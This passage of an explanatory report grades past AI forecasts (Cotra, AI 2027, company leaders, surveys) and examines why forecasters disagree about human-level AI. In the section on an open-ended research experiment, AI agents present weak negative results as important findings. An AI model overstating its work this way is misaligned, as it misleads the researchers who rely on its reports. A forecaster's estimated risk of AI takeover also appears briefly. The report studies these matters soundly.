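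- It could probably make a simple visual novel, a game in which the player chooses how a story continues.
- It solved every problem at the 2026 Olympiad, including the hardest.

Only one of the less likely predictions, that AI would write a paper worthy of a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue, had arguably come true. AI had proved results of that standard, but some people doubted that it could explain them well enough. It was still far from being able to plan a wedding for 100 guests. If Cotra's predictions were well calibrated, about four of the likelier ones and one of the others would come true by the end of the year, so the count was close to what she expected. She was surprised by how early the successes came, and estimates that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify,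 which also makes them easier for AI.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* made many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, compared the actual pace of each measure with the predicted pace. If the scenario has something happen after 12 months and it takes 16, the pace is 75%. In February 2026, they put overall progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July, after more data had come in, a preliminary analysis raised the figure to about 75%.

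The overall figure depends on how they combine the predictions. Averaging over categories gives 58% to 66%, while treating every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo consider the first method better. Results also differed widely between measures:

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
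| OpenAI reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |

METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as in a graph the authors had shared, which contained an error. Someone who relied on the graph would therefore conclude that progress was well behind the forecast, even though it closely matched the model.

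In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved that range to mid-2028 to mid-2030 when they allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff. They also judged that AI was speeding up research less than in the scenario. By November, however, they estimated that this speed-up was about five months ahead of the scenario.

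Progress somewhat slower than *AI 2027* describes is still very fast. The scenario used the year its authors considered most likely, and their median estimates were later. Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

### Forecasts that came too early

In one of the best-known failed predictions about AI, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Five years later, hospitals still employed radiologists and trained new ones. Hinton was thinking mainly about reading scans, but radiologists also perform procedures, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

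Leaders of AI companies have made similar errors over shorter periods. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The blogger jessicata, in *2025 in AI predictions*, judged this false when the deadline passed in September. Some commenters replied that Amodei hadn't defined what he was counting. AI's share could be very different depending on whether he meant all lines of code, useful code or the code at one company.

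Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and jessicata graded that prediction mostly false. In 2025 Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, predicted that by 2026 AI agents would probably do any job on a computer better, faster and more cheaply than people. In July 2026 the best agent still failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

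Most of the predictions for 2025 that jessicata evaluated overestimated AI progress. She notes that the sample isn't representative, because people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect rapid progress. Some sceptics did well. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, correctly predicted that no AI system would solve more than four of a set of difficult tasks by the end of 2025.

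Todd agrees that company leaders were too optimistic, but thinks they were only slightly off. His rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months usually took between six and 18 months. An error of that size is small for a forecast about 2030, though it would be serious for a company planning next year's hiring.

Timing was also the main problem for the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own predictions. Of its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The forecasts had no probabilities, so this record can't show whether they were overconfident. In 2023, for example, the report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. This did happen, but later. Participants in the 2022 tournament made the opposite mistake, expecting the most expensive training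 run in 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million.

### Revenue, work and the economy

Forecasters have underestimated AI revenue. The median participant in the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated baseline of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the correct figure would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

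Forecasts were too low again in 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in revenue by the end of the year, and the two companies passed that by July. Even *AI 2027* predicted only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd reports that most forecasters also slightly underestimated AI use at work. They thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

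Most forecasters expected no large change in economic growth or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right. This was easy to predict, because both usually change slowly and a forecaster who ignored AI entirely would have done just as well.

An older set of forecasts shows a similar split between benchmarks and other measures. In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 Metaculus questions about AI progress, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Open Philanthropy's analysis found forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but chance could explain that error.

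The other measures were imperfect. The questions on computing power were partly about supercomputers that scientists use mainly for simulations. Most of the questions resolved before ChatGPT came out or very soon after, so they couldn't capture much of its economic effect.

### Ranges that are too narrow

People can be overconfident whether they expect fast or slow progress. In late 2024 the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For many of them, readers had to give a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. If the readers were well calibrated, about 90% of those ranges would contain it.

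Carlini (2025) asked readers to give a range for the share of human contestants that the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. The ranges overlapped so little that no result could fall inside more than half of them, so Carlini could tell before the result was known that at least half would be wrong. For example, if 50 people answer 20% to 50% and another 50 answer 70% to 95%, at least 50 of them must be wrong. Any reader could have avoided this by answering 0% to 100%.

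Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, both among readers who expected AI to transform the world and among those who dismissed it. Some readers gave ranges that existing AI had probably already exceeded. His readers aren't a random sample, but eight of nine milestones also fell outside the 90% ranges given by researchers in AI Impacts' 2022 survey. Forecasters who learn that they underestimated the pace of progress should widen their ranges as well as move their medians earlier.

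### Is a record from a fast period a fair test?

Most of these forecasts resolved between 2021 and 2026, when AI progressed unusually fast, so someone who always predicts rapid progress looks more skilful than they would in a slow period. The forecasts in the 2016 survey, graded in 2023, showed no overall bias. AI had improved faster than researchers expected at language but more slowly at games and robotics.

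The results on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad are also closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones, because all four depend on how good language models are. A forecaster who underestimated language models would get all four wrong.

A less obvious bias is that forecasts that are too slow can be proved wrong sooner than forecasts that are too fast. If someone predicts that AI will reach a certain score in 2030 and a model reaches it in 2026, the forecast is already known to be too slow. A forecast that expects too much by 2030 can't be proved wrong until the end of that year. So if five of ten forecasts for 2030 are too slow and five are too fast, any errors found in 2026 will be among the slow ones, and someone counting them would wrongly conclude that people always underestimate AI. This is why LEAP's forecasts for 2030 and the researchers' date of 2054 both count as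 misses today.

Forecasts whose deadlines have passed avoid this problem, and they show a weaker bias. Steinhardt's contest produced two large underestimates. In the survey for 2025, the median forecast was clearly too low on two benchmarks, too high on one and nearly exact on two. *AI 2027* predicted more progress in 2025 than occurred. Forecasters severely underestimated progress in 2021 and 2022, but by 2025 those who followed AI closely had mostly corrected this on benchmarks.

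Moving every forecast earlier because past ones predicted too little progress could overcorrect. It would have made the predictions for SWE-bench Verified worse, and it would be a mistake for 2030 if growth in computing power slows. Todd's experience suggests a more specific correction, which is to give the recent trend more weight. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, and his forecasts improved once he followed it.

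## Why forecasters disagree

In the AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025, people who expected human-level AI soon and people who expected it later predicted benchmark scores about equally well. If the two groups disagreed mainly about how fast scores would rise, one should have done clearly worse. Most of their dispute therefore seems to be about what follows from high scores.

Epoch AI illustrates the disagreement by comparing Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who had argued that the most important changes were decades away. A crucial disagreement between them was how much benchmark progress indicates progress towards machines that can do every task.

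The survey covered only one year, though, and included few sceptics, since 90% of participants expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040. LEAP's experts, who expect AGI later, did underestimate benchmark scores. So expectations about scores explain part of the wider disagreement, but not the disagreement among people who follow AI closely.

### Different milestones

Published dates differ partly because forecasters are predicting different milestones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed three prominent forecasters in November. He spoke with Daniel Kokotajlo and with Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He spoke with Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and used to lead OpenAI's work on making AI do what people intend, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). The table compares their forecasts with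 those of two groups.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI research speeds itself up and produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | over 50% |
| Erdil | the same event | about 20% |
| Erdil | full automation | median 2040 |
| Christiano | superintelligence by November 2027, if nobody slows development | about 1 in 3 |
| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 | 35% to 65% |
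| Median LEAP expert | AGI, if the panel ever agrees that it exists | median 2050 |

Single dates can make a disagreement look larger than it is. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Yet when they answered the same question, Kokotajlo gave a probability of over 50% and Erdil about 20%, and they agreed that this was not a huge difference. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, so evidence four times as likely if the event is coming than if it isn't would move Erdil to about 50%.

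Forecasters who agree on a definition can still disagree about dates. In August three members of the AI Futures Project used the same model to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. The dates by which they saw a 90% chance of its arrival were much further apart, at 2030, 2050 and 2070.

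In a simplified version of their model, Lifland and colleagues subtract 1 from the speed-up that AI gives programmers and assume that the result grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2, the doubling time at five months and the speed-up of an Automated Coder at 20. The result then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. With a doubling time of eight months, it would arrive in June 2029.

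The data don't determine which doubling time is right. Surveys of Anthropic's staff imply about 3.5 months, but Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt thought growth was slower. Since these forecasters influence one another, their independent judgements would probably differ more.

### From benchmark tasks to whole jobs

Sceptics often argue that benchmarks leave out what makes real work difficult. Epoch AI notes that the machine learning problems in RE-Bench give quick feedback and involve little parallel work, whereas researchers at AI companies work with millions of lines of code. Patel argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that models lack basic learning abilities. He thinks it is a mistake to conclude that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work.

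The argument is sound, but it may delay the forecast date less than people assume. If real work needs a time horizon ten times longer than the benchmark indicates, reaching it takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, more doublings. The table gives the delay for this tenfold discount and for larger ones, at the two doubling times used earlier.

| Horizon needed, relative to the benchmark | Extra doublings | Delay at 130 days per doubling | Delay at 196 days per doubling |
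|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 14 months | 21 months |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 28 months | 43 months |
| 1,000 times | 10.0 | 43 months | 64 months |

METR's trends reach a time horizon of one working month in June 2027 or February 2028, depending on the doubling time. With a tenfold discount, the dates become August 2028 and December 2029. If employers also want 80% reliability, which requires roughly another tenfold increase, the dates become October 2029 and September 2031. The discount can therefore push a milestone past 2030, but it can't delay it by decades. Even at the slower pace, a 20-year delay would take 37 extra doublings, which means real work would have to require a horizon more than 100 billion times longer.

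Someone who expects human-level AI to take decades must therefore argue that growth in the length of tasks AI can complete will stop or slow sharply, or that task length is the wrong measure. If the length AI can handle in real work is now a tenth of METR's figure and doubles every three years, it will reach a working month in about 2047. LEAP's experts implied a similar pace when they forecast METR's measure for the years after 2026.

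The objection to task length is harder to test. An employee who has spent years at a company knows its customers and can tell which projects are worth starting, and a longer self-contained task may not test either. Lifland and colleagues partly accept this objection, saying it is unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

Forecasters rely largely on judgement to decide how long a task AI must be able to complete. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three-year tasks to one-year tasks, at 80% reliability, in spring 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He assumes that the achievable task length doubles every four months, so the change made his forecast date only about six months earlier.

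### From checkable to open-ended work

A larger disagreement is over whether progress on checkable tasks spreads to work without a clear measure of success. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two kinds of work. If this is right, trends in mathematics and programming are weak evidence of when AI will match people in more open-ended domains.

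Their main evidence is an experiment on AI research, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

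The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. They had also consulted AI reviewers, who found many of the same faults as the authors and never recommended acceptance over dozens of rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and both had dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours.

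AI-written papers have passed human review before, including at a main conference in 2025. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence because a developer can submit many papers and report only those accepted. Conference reviews are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. The authors in the experiment knew their subject much better than a typical reviewer, but they also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

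Two papers are a small sample, and the models are older than the best ones of December 2026. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model was not the only cause. The experiment also lacks a human baseline. The authors had worked on their questions for months, and nobody gave another researcher six days. But lack of time does not explain the failures well, because the agents finished hours early and spent less than half of their model budget.

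The experiment is evidence of a gap, but one round of tests can't show that the gap is growing. AI can also do some messy tasks. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent developed a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. It needed human help once, after it forgot where some login details were. This task had many messy steps but a clear goal, because Apple either publishes the app or doesn't. The difficulty in research may therefore come more from having to decide what counts as a good result than from messiness.

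Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether models from training runs that cost $10 billion or more can solve new kinds of problems, rather than whether their benchmark scores keep rising. Both sides already expect higher scores, so a further rise would not help decide between them.

### Whether AI research feeds on itself

Patel agrees with sceptics that today's models can't do whole jobs, yet he expects superintelligence by 2030. The two views are compatible if AI can automate enough of AI research to fix its own weaknesses. Forecasters disagree about dates before 2030 mainly because they disagree about how strong this feedback will be. Those who expect it to be strong have less reason to worry about what current models lack.

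Erdil says he differs from Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly on how likely a "software-only singularity" is. In this scenario, AI research keeps accelerating without more computing power or outside data, until a company has made perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, because he thinks the evidence is too weak to justify a higher estimate.

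Kokotajlo's figure is higher because he thinks that AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. He thinks problems such as AI needing far more data than people do would disappear relatively quickly, and AI could then learn from all sorts of experience.

Moderate disagreements about each step can produce a large disagreement about the result. Suppose one forecaster gives a 75% chance that AI automates its own research by 2029 and, if it does, a 75% chance of a large acceleration. Another gives 45% for each. Their combined chances are 56% and 20%, a gap close to the one between Kokotajlo and Erdil, although neither of them used these numbers.

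METR's assessment of Anthropic made strong feedback more plausible, but it measured progress while people were still doing much of the research, so it can't show what happens once they stop. Sarma and colleagues add that, as improvements become harder to find, automating more research may be necessary just to maintain the current pace. A rise in the share of research that AI does is therefore weaker evidence of acceleration than a rise in the rate of improvement.

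### Trends or base rates

Forecasters must also decide how much weight to give a few years of fast growth relative to a longer history. Predictions of human-level AI have a poor record. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 such predictions, in which experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from those that had already failed. Forecasters tended to place human-level AI about 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were asked.

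This history is a good reason to distrust dates based on intuition. It is less relevant to forecasts that extend a measured trend, because most earlier forecasters had no comparable measurements, but these forecasts can also be wrong if the trend ends.

Forecasters can reach very different conclusions from the same data if they weight trends and base rates differently. Suppose a milestone has a 90% chance of arriving before 2030 if the trend continues, and a 6% chance if older base rates are a better guide. A forecaster who gives the trend 80% of the weight would put the overall chance at 73%, while one who gives it 20% would put it at 23%.

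Past results support giving trends more weight on some questions than on others. Trends have been the better guide to benchmark scores, but people who expected little change have been right about economic growth and employment. Kokotajlo's record shows a similar split. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call the technical predictions in his 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like* "eerily accurate", but say his predictions about AI's social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo conceded this in a discussion with one of them.

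### Who forecasts, and who pays them

A group's median forecast depends partly on how it recruits its members. The AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. About three-quarters of its participants saw more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. People with such worries have a strong reason to follow AI and answer surveys about it, so the group's early dates are weak evidence of what experts in general believe.

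Money can also influence forecasts. Sarma and colleagues note that the companies with the shortest timelines are often the ones investing the most, so a company's spending isn't independent evidence for its forecast. Companies also choose which evidence to publish. In July OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had saved its researchers several weeks by helping to train a smaller model. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document describing GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities and risks doesn't mention this.

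But a forecaster's employer is a poor guide to what they believe. Erdil, who works for a leading AI company, expects slower progress than Kokotajlo, who doesn't work for one. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board, but argues that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can keep their models and research secure. Sceptics have commitments too. Kapoor and colleagues have founded a research organization, STABL, on the premise that human institutions limit how fast AI changes society.

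Selection doesn't explain all of the disagreement either. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters and experts still disagreed substantially about AI's risks after months of structured discussion. New evidence on the specific points where forecasters differ may therefore do more to settle the dispute than further argument.

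### The main positions and what would change them

Kokotajlo and Lifland make the most direct case for human-level AI in many domains before 2030. If METR is right, AI is already speeding up progress at a leading company. Even without further acceleration, Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, which could then work on whatever still holds models back in other domains.

Outsiders can soon check this position's predictions. If a second assessment in late 2027 found that AI still sped up progress by a factor of only about 1.7, the feedback would be much weaker than the AI Futures Project's model implies. A missed date would at first be weaker evidence. Mowshowitz, who puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

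Christiano expects the same mechanism but is less confident about its timing. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), his main short-term worry is that automating AI development will rapidly increase the amount and quality of research labour. He puts the risk of AI taking over within the next year at around 10%. He thinks even a one-in-three chance of superintelligence by then would be alarming enough to justify slowing down.

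He gives a two-in-three chance that superintelligence won't arrive by November 2027, so its absence then would hardly count against his forecast. Companies' internal records would be more informative, especially if they showed that AI was doing more of the research without making it faster. Patel also asked him why revenue growth is slowing if progress has doubled. Persistently slow revenue growth would be some evidence that better research isn't producing AI that can do more of customers' work, although a chip shortage could also slow growth.

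Erdil doubts the feedback loop, but he still expects AI to keep improving. He predicts that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online games store, and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed. His 2040 median also looks earlier than the timelines of several decades he used to defend, although the milestones may differ. Someone could therefore accept his forecast and still expect AI to reach human level in many separate domains before 2030.

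Erdil's predictions for 2027 won't settle his dispute with Kokotajlo even if they come true, because Kokotajlo presumably expects at least as much progress by then. The decisive evidence would be how progress responds to limits on computing power and data. If a company made much faster progress without much more computing power or outside data, Erdil would have to take a software-only singularity more seriously. If progress instead slowed whenever the supply of chips did, Kokotajlo and Christiano would have reason to lower their estimates.

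Kapoor and colleagues call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think that people and organizations will adapt more slowly. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They want to study how to make trials faster.

The claim about society builds on the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that compares AI to electricity and the internet. In their later guide to the essay, they argue that AI has most of its effects when people deploy it, and that many limits on its power lie outside the technology, so AI can't remove them just by improving its own design. On this view, AI could pass every test of legal skill by 2029 while courts and law firms still work much as they do now.

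Each claim needs different evidence. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their research tests regularly with better models. If the original authors began to accept the agents' papers, the claim that open-ended work lags far behind would be hard to maintain. The claim about society would look wrong if AI quickly transformed a heavily regulated field such as medicine. Slow change wouldn't prove it right, because even technologies that eventually transform an economy often need years of other investment first, as Sarma and colleagues note.

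LEAP's experts answer a more demanding question than the other forecasters, because LEAP's definition of AGI covers every primarily non-physical occupation. Some of these occupations provide little training data or require abilities that nobody knows how to measure, so a long delay is plausible.

If AI succeeded at eight-hour software tasks earlier than the experts forecast, they would have a reason to bring forward their dates for software, but not necessarily for AGI. Rapid gains in several occupations where computers can't check the work would be a much stronger reason to bring forward the AGI date.
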